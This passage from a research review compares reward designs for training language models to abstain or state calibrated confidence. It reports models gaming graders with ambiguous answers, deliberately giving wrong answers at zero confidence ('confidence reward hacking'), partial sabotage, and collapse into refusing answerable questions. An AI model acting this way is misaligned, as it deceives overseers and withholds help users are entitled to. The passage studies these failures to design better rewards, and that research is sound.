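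But a model that begins to abstain makes fewer attempts, so more questions look unsolvable, which again rewards abstaining. To counter this, KARL trains in two stages. In the first stage, half the questions use a binary reward, under which groups with only errors and abstentions have no effect. The other half use the new reward, so that the model doesn't stop abstaining altogether. In the second stage, all questions use the new reward. The table shows what each part contributes for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions.

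| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| New reward throughout | 36.0% | 50.0% | 14.0% |
| First stage only | 50.6% | 18.0% | 31.4% |
| Both stages | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| Both stages, with only the binary reward in the first | 55.5% | 0.0% | 44.5% |

The new reward alone did little better than the three-way reward, so most of the gain in correct answers comes from the first stage. In the last row, the model had stopped abstaining by the end of the first stage, so the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce. Extending the first stage from a quarter to three-quarters of training raised correct answers from 41% to 44%, but also raised errors from 19% to 24%.

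KARL also worked well on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions that the team did not use in training. It cut Llama's errors from 44% to 10% and raised correct answers from 56% to 58%. The three-way reward cut errors to 4%, but correct answers fell to 39%.

On Natural Questions, Qwen2.5-7B answered 26% of questions correctly and 24% wrongly when trained with KARL, compared with 12% and 5% with the three-way reward. Gao and colleagues rank KARL first on a reliability score that gives substantial credit for coverage, but the three-way reward scores higher on accuracy minus error rate, at 6.8 points to 2.1. KARL is the better choice for this model only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about three-quarters of the benefit from a correct one. Its higher error rate is unsurprising, because it penalises abstaining as much as a wrong answer when even one response in eight is correct.

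Gao and colleagues also had to prevent the model from exploiting the grader. When a language model alone sorted responses into correct, wrong and abstaining, training encouraged ambiguous answers that could count as correct if they contained the right fact and as abstentions if they didn't. The team therefore detected abstentions by matching fixed phrases and used the grading model only to judge the remaining answers.

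### AWA-RL: a separate reward for each question

Search agents are especially prone to collapse into abstention, because answering takes them several searches and abstaining takes a single step. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. When they started from the ordinary model, a reward of only 0.05 for abstaining led to 99.9% abstention. With no reward for abstaining, the same model learned to get 49% of the questions right, far above the 5% accuracy at which answering and abstaining earn the same average reward. The model could therefore have scored higher by learning to answer, but early in training, before it had learned to search well, even this small reward may have been worth more than an attempt.

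The model's starting point made a large difference. After the team trained it to imitate 5,000 search examples from a stronger model, a reward of 0.2 produced 24% abstention and no collapse. Adding unanswerable questions to the training data, without any special reward, also had opposite effects depending on the starting point. When these questions made up 30% of the data, the model abstained on 52% of the test questions if it started from scratch and on 2% if it had first learned by imitation.

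Their method, AWA-RL, gives each question its own reward for abstaining, based on the share $\hat p$ of correct answers from an earlier version that had trained without abstention. The reward is

$$1 - \hat p^{\,\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is a setting between 0 and 1 that they call the courage factor. With $\gamma = 1$, abstaining earns more than an attempt when the success rate is below 50%. With $\gamma = 0.2$, this is true only below about 25%. The method also compares the share of abstentions in each batch with the share that these success rates would predict. If the model abstains too often, the reward for abstaining falls, down to −1 when every response abstains. Fixed rewards have no such brake.

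These are the results after imitation training, averaged over three datasets.

| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
| AWA-RL, $\gamma = 0.2$ | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 43.8% | 42.1% | 14.1% |
| AWA-RL, $\gamma = 1$ | 45.8% | 38.3% | 15.9% |

At an error rate of about 28%, AWA-RL produced 4 points more correct answers than a fixed reward. At stricter settings this advantage largely disappeared, because AWA-RL's 2 extra points of correct answers came with nearly 2 extra points of errors. Its clearest benefit is stability. Starting from the ordinary model with $\gamma = 0.2$, it reached 46% correct answers and 25% abstentions, whereas small fixed rewards had led to collapse.

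The experiments cover one model and one type of task. A developer also has to measure the model's success rate on every training question beforehand. Zhang and colleagues warn that language models tend to do worse on topics related to minority cultures and other under-represented groups. A model whose reward depends on its past success rate could therefore abstain more often on those topics.

### UCPO: comparing answers only with answers

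Zeng and colleagues change how GRPO compares responses. Their method, UCPO, normalises correct and wrong answers among themselves, so abstentions don't affect their scores. An abstention gets the score of a correct answer multiplied by

$$g = \frac{w}{u+w}(1-u) - \frac{c}{c+w}\,u$$

where $c$, $w$ and $u$ are the shares of correct, wrong and abstaining responses. The first term encourages abstention when errors are common and abstentions are rare. The second discourages it as abstentions spread, especially if most attempts succeed.

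In the group with one correct answer, four wrong ones and three abstentions, $g$ is 0.28 and each abstention scores +0.56, almost the same as under ordinary GRPO. The difference appears as the model abstains more. If 20% of attempts are right, $g$ reaches zero when about 62% of responses are abstentions and is negative beyond that, so training pushes the model back toward answering. If 80% of attempts are right, $g$ reaches zero at about 29%. UCPO therefore prevents collapse in theory, but it has no clear threshold for when to answer. A three-way reward with a threshold of 50% would favour always abstaining when 20% of attempts are right and always answering when 80% are, whereas UCPO favours a mixture in both cases.

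(The method skips groups that don't contain both a correct and a wrong answer. With only eight responses per group, it also averages $g$ with the value for the whole batch and stretches the result, because the shares in a small group are noisy.)

UCPO cut Llama-3.1-8B's errors from 81% to 42% on the mathematics tests where fixed rewards had made it abstain too much, and kept correct answers at 19%. Without the changing multiplier, the model abstained on about 80% of the problems. On two multiple-choice tests, however, it answered 36% of questions correctly after UCPO training, compared with 44% before training and 49% after training with a binary reward.

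Part of that loss may be lucky guesses that UCPO turned into abstentions. To check this for Qwen3-8B, the team looked at how a model trained with a binary reward did on the questions where UCPO abstained. It got 46% of these right, compared with 73% of all questions. UCPO therefore tended to abstain on harder questions, but 46% is well above the 25% expected from random guessing, so UCPO also withheld many answers that the other model could give.

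### Leaving abstention until deployment

Che and colleagues propose removing the option to abstain from training. The model must answer every question and report its confidence. The reward is higher when the answer is correct and when the reported confidence is accurate, as measured by a Brier score. After training, the developer sets a confidence threshold and withholds answers below it. The model can't learn to abstain on everything because it never chooses whether to answer, and every response includes an answer that can be checked.

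They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B this way on the same mix of questions that had led to collapse. At the 82% threshold, coverage rose from 47% to 78–81%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In a single run with the 7B model, coverage reached 98% and accuracy 94%. A developer could also change the threshold without retraining, for example to show more answers to someone preparing for a quiz and fewer to a nurse checking a dose.

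In these experiments, a small added component estimated confidence from the model's internal state, and the quality of this component limited the smaller model's results. Che and colleagues did not test confidence that the model states in words, which may reflect how committed the model is to an answer more than whether the answer is right.

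## How does a reward pay for accurate confidence?

A developer can set a cut-off after training only if the model's stated confidence is informative. Without special training it usually isn't, because models tend to state high confidence in almost everything. A confidence-conditioned reward depends on both the stated confidence and whether the answer is correct, and a well-designed one is highest on average when the model states its honest probability of being correct. The model can learn this probability from whether its answers to many questions are right or wrong, without being given it directly.

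### A bet on an answer already given

The simplest version leaves the answer alone and trains only the confidence. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, describe it as a betting game. The model first answers a question. In a separate step, it writes a whole number from 0 to 10 for how sure it is, which becomes a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. The reward is

$$\log q \ \text{ if the answer is right}, \qquad \log(1-q) \ \text{ if it is wrong}$$

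A right answer stated with 90% confidence scores −0.11 and a wrong one −2.30. At 60% confidence, the scores are −0.51 and −0.92. If the answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% scores −0.67 on average and stating 90% scores −0.98. For any true probability $p$, the average $p\log q + (1-p)\log(1-q)$ is highest at $q = p$. (The team rescaled the reward and kept $q$ slightly away from 0 and 1, where the logarithm can become infinite.)

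This reward gives no credit for correctness itself. A wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero gets the best possible score, so training the answer on the same reward could teach the model to give wrong answers with zero confidence. Bani-Harouni and colleagues prevent this by updating the model only on its stated confidence.

They trained Llama-3-8B with PPO on TriviaQA. Its expected calibration error fell from 35 percentage points to 2, while accuracy stayed at 63%. The chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 59% to 86%. A separate classifier that read the model's internal activations had an equally low calibration error, but its chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one was slightly lower, at 82%. In the same comparison, PPO-M and PPO-C, the two methods of Leng and colleagues that work without reference answers, had calibration errors of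 33 and 36 points, about the same as the model before training.

The training carried over only partly to other questions. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, calibration error fell from 45 points to 11. On CommonsenseQA it stayed at about 29 points, although the confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than before.

### Adding a reward for being right

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train the answer and the confidence together. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), starts from the binary reward and subtracts a Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome. With $z = 1$ for a right answer and $z = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

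$$z - (q - z)^2$$

The table applies it to an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

Stating the true 60% earns most, and being 30 points too high costs as much as being 30 points too low. In general the average reward is

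$$p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The second term is the penalty for misstating the confidence, and it is zero when $q = p$. That leaves $p^2$, which grows with the chance of being right. If the model can choose between an answer with a 60% chance of being right and one with a 30% chance, reporting the true probability gives an expected reward of 0.36 for the first and 0.09 for the second. So the model does best by giving its most probable answer and reporting its true probability, as Damani and colleagues prove.

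The first and last rows of the table match the three-way reward. Stating 0% confidence earns 0 whether the answer is right or wrong, as abstaining does, and stating 100% earns +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. In the rows in between, the model commits only partly to its answer.

### The same reward as an average of penalties

The RLCR reward is closely related to the penalties for wrong answers. If a model raises its stated confidence from 75% to 76%, it gains about 0.005 if the answer is right and loses about 0.015 if it is wrong. The ratio of loss to gain is 3 to 1, the same as under a penalty of 3, which sets a threshold of 75%. At any other confidence level, a small increase likewise has the same ratio of loss to gain as the penalty that sets its threshold at that level.

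Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derive the reward from this idea. They start with a confidence threshold $t$ and a reward of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and $2t-1$ for abstaining. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above $t$, and every reward stays between −1 and 1. Kalai and colleagues' penalty sets the same threshold but grows without limit as $t$ approaches 100%.

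Now suppose the model states a confidence $q$, and a fixed rule shows its answer if $q$ is at least $t$ and abstains otherwise. Nobody knows in advance which threshold a user will want, so Wu and colleagues average the reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1. For a correct answer this gives

$$\int_0^q 1\,dt + \int_q^1 (2t-1)\,dt = q + (q - q^2) = 2q - q^2$$

For a wrong answer, the first integral is $-q$ and the total is $-q^2$. These totals are exactly the RLCR rewards. If the answer is right and the stated confidence is 60%, for example, the rule shows the answer for 60% of thresholds, which contributes 0.6. It abstains for the other 40%, earning 0.6 on average, which adds 0.24. The total is 0.84, as in the table.

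The average can also give thresholds different weights. Weights proportional to $1/(t(1-t))$ produce a logarithmic reward like the one in *Rewarding Doubt*. A threshold of 99% then counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%, which is why the logarithmic reward penalises confident errors so heavily. The choice between the two formulas therefore depends on which users matter most, and someone who expects many users with very strict requirements has a reason to prefer the logarithmic one.

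Forecasters knew these relationships long before language models. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) traces them to 1966 work by Shuford and colleagues, which Schervish reinterpreted in 1989. Schervish also showed that, apart from technical exceptions, every proper scoring rule is a weighted average of threshold scores, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) extend this result to rewards that also give credit for accuracy. They prove that a weighted average of Kalai and colleagues' original scores, with some weight on every threshold, favours both honest confidence and the answer most likely to be right.

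### How well RLCR works

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each with eight paragraphs. To vary how uncertain the model would be, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer from two-thirds of the questions. The model reasoned, answered, analysed what might be wrong, and then stated its confidence. They tested it on HotpotQA questions with all the necessary paragraphs, and on six other datasets it had not trained on, covering trivia, common sense, science and mathematics.

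| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other datasets: accuracy | Other datasets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Binary reward plus separate classifier | 63.0% | 7 points | 53.9% | 24 points |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

The model trained with the binary reward got 37% of the HotpotQA questions wrong and had a calibration error of 37 points, the same as if it had claimed 100% confidence every time. Its stated confidence was in fact almost always between 90% and 100%. It is a weak baseline because it was never trained to state confidence. The classifier, a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right, is a stronger baseline. RLCR did slightly better than the classifier on both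 tests without needing a second model.

On the other datasets, the error of 21 points is less than half that of the binary reward but still large. Damani and colleagues also sampled several answers to each question and added up the model's confidence in each distinct answer. Since only one can be right, the total should not exceed 100%. The total was close to 100% on HotpotQA but exceeded it on unfamiliar datasets, so the model was still giving high confidence to answers that contradict each other.

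The improvement comes mainly from the reward rather than the written analysis. When the team asked the binary-reward model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 37 to 34 points. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its error rose to 9 points, but its responses were less than half as long. The size of the benefit also depends on the starting model. The error fell from 38 to 9 points with OLMo-2-7B, but only from 36 to 23 with the newer Qwen3-8B.

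In mathematics, RLCR matched the binary reward in accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%) and cut calibration error from 26 points to 10, the same as the separate classifier's. The model's written analyses were generic, so the team tried a supervised warm-up before reinforcement learning, fine-tuning the model on 500 solutions with analyses by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. With this warm-up, calibration improved slightly, but accuracy on non-mathematical datasets fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

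Most of this loss came from a formatting fault. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the space for the final answer. Adding a line to the prompt that told it not to put arbitrary numbers there for non-mathematical questions raised accuracy to 49.8%. The calibration error on those datasets rose from 18 points to 21, still below the 25 points without the warm-up.

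### Stating the threshold in the prompt

A more direct approach is to tell the model the threshold and let it decide whether to answer. Wu and colleagues tried this first. For each training question, they drew a random threshold, stated it in the prompt using the wording Kalai and colleagues proposed, and applied the matching penalty. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on competition mathematics and tested it during the first 60 training steps.

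After training with random thresholds, the model still abstained about as often whatever the threshold in the prompt. It abstained even at a threshold of 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty, and so often gave fewer correct answers than a model trained on the binary reward. Wu and colleagues thought the random thresholds made the training signal too noisy to learn from. Mohamadi and colleagues, whose model had also responded only slightly to a stated penalty, suspected that a small model can't learn to adapt to every penalty at once.

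He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found that a single small model can learn to follow such targets. They reproduced the earlier failure to learn this and traced it to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. With that division, the size of the penalty affects the update only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Such groups were rare in their training runs and became rarer. Without the division, the penalty keeps its size, but questions with thresholds near 100% dominate the updates because their penalties are so large.

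Their method, RLEC, drops the division and multiplies all three rewards by $(1-t)^b$. This shrinks the rewards at high thresholds without changing when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. The exponent $b$ rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the differences between thresholds are strong at first and the updates become steadier later. When the team put the division back, the threshold again had no effect on the model's behaviour. But the division can't explain every failure, because Mohamadi and colleagues had also left it out and their method still failed. Unequal penalties may have been the cause there.

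With RLEC, Qwen3-4B abstained on about 19% of questions at a stated threshold of 10% and on 49% at a threshold of 90%, averaged over eight benchmarks. Accuracy on attempted questions rose from 68% to 81%. The model therefore responded to the threshold, but at the 90% threshold its accuracy fell short of the required minimum of 90%.

### Stating confidence and cutting off afterwards

Before RLEC, Wu and colleagues had avoided the problem by removing the threshold from training. Their model always answers, states its confidence and receives the averaged reward, and the threshold is applied afterwards. They trained Qwen3-4B this way on the same mathematics problems and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. The last column gives the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

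| Model | Accuracy when always answering | Calibration error | Right ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 29% | 63 points | 72% |
| Qwen3-4B, binary reward | 36% | 56 points | 79% |
| Qwen3-4B, averaged reward | 40% | 18 points | 90% |
| GPT-5, prompted for confidence | 68% | 16 points | 71% |

The averaged reward cut calibration error by two-thirds compared with the binary reward. Accuracy rose by 4 points, but with 100 problems this gain may be chance. Wu and colleagues also added up the correct and wrong answers that remain at every possible cut-off. The ratio of correct to wrong answers in these totals was about 2.2 times the ratio when the model always answers, compared with 1.2 times for GPT-5.

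They conclude that a small model can surpass much larger ones at judging its own answers. This is true of the ranking on these problems, which the small model had trained for, while GPT-5 had only a prompt. GPT-5 was still the more reliable source because it started from far higher accuracy. Averaged over the cut-offs, it gave about 2.6 correct answers for each wrong one, compared with 1.5 for the small model.

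The team then tested the model on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions unrelated to its training, and it got only 5.8% right. Its calibration error was 46 points, down from 82 before training, and the chance that it gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 56% to 70%. Wu and colleagues describe this as a transferable skill on a par with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had an error of 45 points, and Grok 4, which had 31.

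Some of the skill transferred, but not enough to be useful. The model was right 6% of the time and had a calibration error of 46 points, so its stated confidence averaged roughly 50%. With a cut-off at 50% confidence, it showed a correct answer or withheld a wrong one on 54% of the questions. Because so few of its answers were correct, nearly all of the remaining 46% must have been wrong answers that it showed. A model that stated 6% confidence every time would have had almost no calibration error and shown no wrong answers.

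Wu and colleagues also tested a measure of confidence that needs no extra training. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward a response will get. When the reward is for correctness, this prediction can be read as the probability that the response is correct. The critic was better calibrated than the stated confidence on BeyondAIME, with an error of 6 points, but much worse on SimpleQA, with an error of 67 points.

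### Combining a confidence penalty with abstention

RLCR and the averaged reward leave abstention to a rule outside the model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, put both into one reward for models that answer from retrieved documents. Here the model does not state its confidence. The method uses the average probability the model gave to the words of its response, $c$, and rewards an answer with

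$$\pm 1 - 0.5\,(c - z)^2$$

A wrong answer therefore receives a reward between −1 and −1.5, depending on how confidently the model produced it, and a correct one receives between 0.5 and 1.

The reward for abstaining depends on the other responses to the same question. The method uses the correct and wrong answers in the group to estimate the probability that the model's accuracy on this question is below 50%. In a group with one correct answer, four wrong ones and three abstentions, that probability is 89%, and each abstention gets a reward of +0.39. With four correct answers and one wrong one, the probability is 11%, and each abstention gets −0.39. If every response abstains, the reward is 0.

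Zhang and colleagues compared this with TruthRL's three-way reward, giving both methods the same five Wikipedia passages per question. These figures are averages of their published scores on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA.

| Model | Three-way reward: correct / abstained / wrong | CalibraRL: correct / abstained / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 42% / 37% / 20% | 36% / 50% / 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38% / 39% / 23% | 40% / 41% / 19% |

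CalibraRL gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones for Qwen. For Llama, it lost one correct answer for each error avoided, a result that a slightly stricter threshold could also have produced. Removing the confidence penalty lowered accuracy on attempted questions by only 1.3 points for Llama and 0.7 for Qwen.

They also report that calibration error fell by 31% on average compared with the untrained models. That figure covers only the questions each model attempted, and the trained models attempted fewer and got a larger share of them right. On Natural Questions, Llama's accuracy on attempted questions rose from 43% to 69%. An overconfident model that skips the questions it would get wrong also becomes better calibrated on the rest, so the fall in calibration error doesn't show that the models' confidence became more accurate. The proof for RLCR doesn't apply here either, because the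 model can't choose its confidence separately from its answer.

### One model, many cut-offs

A model that states its confidence can serve both the quiz player, with a confidence cut-off of 50%, and the nurse, with a cut-off of 90%. A developer can also show readers the confidence and let them decide whether to rely on the answer.

A model trained on a single reward for abstaining offers much less choice. Damani and colleagues trained one with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for abstaining, then asked for its confidence in every answer. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was 31 points, compared with 3 for RLCR. They argue that such a reward teaches a model only whether its confidence is above or below one threshold, though this model also hadn't been trained to state its confidence as a number.

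Confidence can also help choose among several answers to the same question. Damani and colleagues had the RLCR model answer each question repeatedly and weighted each vote by its stated confidence, which gave higher accuracy than a simple majority vote. Wu and colleagues point out that good calibration doesn't guarantee this benefit. If a model gives one right and one wrong answer to a question and states 50% confidence in both, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help choose between them.

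He et al. found that their RLCR model stated confidence only in steps of 10 points, so thresholds of 81% and 90% withheld exactly the same answers. RLEC, which takes the threshold from the prompt, responded to much smaller changes in it. They compared the two methods at ten thresholds $t$ from 0 to 90%, giving $1-t$ points for each correct answer and deducting $t$ for each wrong one. RLCR scored higher with a 4-billion-parameter model (0.235 against 0.214 points per question), and RLEC scored higher with a 30-billion-parameter model (0.261 against 0.236).

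Neither method made the cut-off reliable on obscure facts. With both methods, the accuracy of the answers the larger models gave on a verified version of SimpleQA averaged 37 percentage points below the requested level. The nurse's 90% cut-off is therefore of little use until the developer has checked, on questions like the nurse's, how many of the answers above it are right.

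## How can confidence rewards go wrong?

A model can be perfectly calibrated by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it. If this earns a higher reward than trying to answer correctly, training teaches the model to give wrong answers deliberately. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking.

The table shows the average reward for an honest attempt, in which the model gives its best answer and states its true chance of being right. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0 under all four rewards.

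| Reward | Honest attempt, 60% chance | Honest attempt, 40% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Minus the Brier score | −0.24 | −0.24 |
| 1 if correct, minus the Brier score | +0.36 | +0.16 |
| 1 if correct, minus twice the Brier score | +0.12 | −0.08 |
| 1 if correct, plus the logarithmic score | −0.07 | −0.27 |

With the Brier score alone, a model scores better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence than by making an honest attempt, on every question it isn't certain about. Adding a reward of 1 for a correct answer fixes this and gives the RLCR reward. Doubling the weight on the Brier score brings the problem back for questions the model has less than a 50% chance of answering correctly. If the logarithmic score replaces the Brier score in the RLCR reward, the problem occurs below about 65%.

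### How large the reward for correctness must be

Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a correct answer with stated confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. Tan and colleagues set three conditions for a reward that a model can't hack. Interpretability requires $f$ to rise with confidence and $g$ to fall. Proper scoring requires the average reward to be highest when the model states its true chance of being right. Best effort requires the average reward of an honest model to rise with that chance. They prove that proper scoring implies interpretability, so a designer only has to check proper scoring and best effort.

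Best effort also rules out partial sabotage. A model with a 60% chance of answering a question correctly could write gibberish a third of the time, lower its success rate to 40% and honestly report 40% confidence. The model gains from this whenever the reward is higher at 40% than at 60%.

The condition is easy to check. Under a proper scoring rule, if an honest model's chance of being right rises slightly from $p$, its average reward changes at the rate

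$$f(p) - g(p)$$

So a correct answer must never earn less than a wrong one stated with the same confidence. Since $f$ rises with confidence and $g$ falls, the gap is smallest at zero confidence, so we only need to check it there. With the Brier score alone, a correct answer at zero confidence earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. To offset this difference, the reward for correctness must be at least as large as the weight on the Brier score.

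With the logarithmic score, no finite reward for correctness can guarantee that a correct answer earns more than a wrong one, because a correct answer given with zero confidence scores minus infinity. Damani and colleagues had already pointed out that this score can favour wrong answers, and that any bounded proper scoring rule is safe with a large enough reward for correctness. Limiting the range of confidence solves the problem by bounding the score. In the experiments of Tan and colleagues, the lowest confidence a model could state counted as about 0.5%, and a correct answer at that confidence scores −5.3. A correctness reward about 5.3 times the weight on the logarithmic score is then enough.

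### Where models failed on purpose

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with each of these rewards. The table shows accuracy after training. One of its three datasets is a variant of HotpotQA like the one used for RLCR, with none, one or both of the needed paragraphs removed. The other two, BigMath and DeepMath-103K, contain mathematics problems.

| Reward | HotpotQA: none / one / both needed paragraphs missing | DeepMath, easiest third | BigMath |
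|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% / 43% / 21% | 53% | 67% |
| Brier or logarithmic score only | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 20% / 6% / 2% | 0% | 63% |
| Correctness and twice the Brier score | 53% / 23% / 10% | 0% | 67% |
| Correctness and 0.19 times the logarithmic score | 63% / 42% / 21% | 53% | 67% |
| Correctness and Brier score (RLCR) | 63% / 42% / 20% | 51% | 67% |

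Every reward that met the conditions avoided the failure, including the logarithmic one with a small weight and a limited range of confidence. Some of the other rewards failed only partly. When the reward used twice the Brier score, accuracy on the HotpotQA variant fell by about a sixth on questions that came with both needed paragraphs and by more than half on questions that came with neither. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy could miss a loss concentrated in some questions, especially if the model was also improving on easier ones.

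However, the break-even points don't predict failures on individual questions. On the hardest third of BigMath, the model trained for correctness alone got only 32% right, yet doubling the Brier weight left accuracy there almost unchanged. On DeepMath, doubling the weight wiped out accuracy even on the easiest third, where the model could have got about half right. Difficulty across the whole dataset may matter more. With the correctness reward, the model got about two-thirds of all questions right on BigMath and the original HotpotQA, where accuracy didn't suffer serious damage, and far fewer on the two datasets where it did. This resembles abstention collapse, in which losses on hard questions make the model abstain on easy ones too. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when hacking occurs.

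In some hacked responses the model wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which is an honest abstention that the grader marks as wrong. If the weight on the Brier score is $k$ and a correct answer receives a reward of 1, this kind of abstention has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt when the model's confidence is below $(k-1)/k$. A weight of 10 would therefore give the nurse's 90% threshold, but with the same risk of collapse as any other reward for abstaining.

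Tan and colleagues suggest creating such a threshold on purpose, by subtracting one constant from the reward for correct answers and another from the reward for wrong ones. Their construction doesn't put the threshold where they intend. It ensures that the reward rises with ability above the intended threshold, but not that an honest attempt earns more than a deliberate error. For RLCR with an intended threshold of 50%, an honest attempt with a 60% chance of being correct would earn 0.01 on average, while a deliberate error with zero confidence would earn 0.25.

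### Honest rewards that lean to one side

A reward can meet all three conditions and still treat overconfidence and underconfidence differently. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, derived an example from Kalai and colleagues' original scores, with their unbounded penalty of $t/(1-t)$. Averaging these over all thresholds, as in the derivation of the RLCR reward, gives $q$ for a correct answer with stated confidence $q$. For a wrong answer it gives

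$$-\int_0^q \frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = q + \ln(1-q)$$

The RLCR reward comes instead from the bounded scores of Wu, Liu and colleagues. Their rescaling multiplies the gaps between the scores by $2(1-t)$, where $t$ is the certainty a user wants, so a user who wants 90% certainty counts a ninth as much in the average as one who wants 10%. Removing the rescaling makes both count equally and penalises confident errors far more heavily. A wrong answer given with 99% confidence scores −3.6 under the unbounded version and −0.98 under RLCR.

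Tan and colleagues place the unbounded version, which they call the Brier-log hybrid, at one end of a spectrum and the binary reward, which ignores confidence, at the other. RLCR is in the middle, with two adjustable families of rewards between it and the ends. In terms of Kalai and colleagues' scores, RLCR gives each threshold $t$ a weight proportional to $1-t$. The overconfident family divides this weight by $1+kt$, which favours users who accept more risk, and the underconfident family divides it by $1+k(1-t)$, which favours stricter users. A larger $k$ moves the reward further from RLCR.

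The table shows the average reward a model loses by misstating a 60% chance by 30 points in either direction. The last two columns give results for Qwen2.5-3B on BigMath. A positive overconfidence figure means that average confidence exceeded accuracy.

| Reward | Loss from stating 90% | Loss from stating 30% | Overconfidence after training | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0 | 0 | +32 points | 32 points |
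| Overconfident family, $k=1000$ | 0.01 | 0.02 | +18 points | 18 points |
| Overconfident family, $k=1$ | 0.06 | 0.08 | +2 points | 6 points |
| RLCR | 0.09 | 0.09 | +2 points | 2 points |
| Underconfident family, $k=4$ | 0.17 | 0.09 | −4 points | 4 points |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.25 | 0.08 | +1 point | 5 points |

A perfect learner would state 60% under every reward except the binary one, even if it was unsure whether its chance of being right was 50% or 70%, because only the average matters. The difference between the two losses affects imperfect learners. If a model's stated confidence varies at random around its target, a lower target is safer under the hybrid, because an overstatement is penalised three times as heavily as an understatement of the same size.

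In training, the predicted trend is clear at the overconfident end but weak elsewhere. RLCR and the hybrid differed by only about 2 points in average confidence. RLCR had the lower calibration error, but the hybrid separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better, giving a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 85% of the time, compared with 82% for RLCR.

The hybrid did much worse on DeepMath. Although it gives the model no reason to answer wrongly, accuracy on the easiest third of problems was 33%, compared with 51% for RLCR and 53% for the binary reward. This may be partly because the hybrid rewards early progress so little. When a model has a 10% chance of answering correctly and honestly states 10%, a small increase in that chance raises the hybrid reward about a tenth as much as the binary reward and about half as much as RLCR. A reward that meets the three conditions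 always increases as the model improves, but the increase may be too small for the model to learn quickly.

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues designed their rule to evaluate models rather than train them. On SimpleQA, the twelve models they tested, from 2024 and 2025, all had negative average scores, so they would have scored higher by stating zero confidence in every answer. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) notes that the rule can also let one answer dominate the result. A wrong answer at 99.9% confidence scores −5.9, which cancels about six correct answers at the same confidence. Anyone using the rule as a training reward therefore has good reason to cap the stated confidence.

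### What a stated number tracks

All of these rewards treat stated confidence as an estimate of the chance of being right, but models may not be reporting that before such training. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered a question and stated their confidence without being told what would follow. Later, each model saw its own answer again and either committed to showing it to an imaginary user or replaced it with "I don't know".

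Models' stated confidence predicted whether they committed to an answer or withheld it better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The first was measured by the chance that a randomly chosen committed answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen withheld one, and the second by the same comparison between right and wrong answers. Across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and confidence format, the first figure was 16 percentage points higher on average. The eight models included GPT-4o, Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 3 Flash, and the gap was about as large in reasoning models as in the others. There was no such gap on average for the probabilities that models assigned to their answer options.

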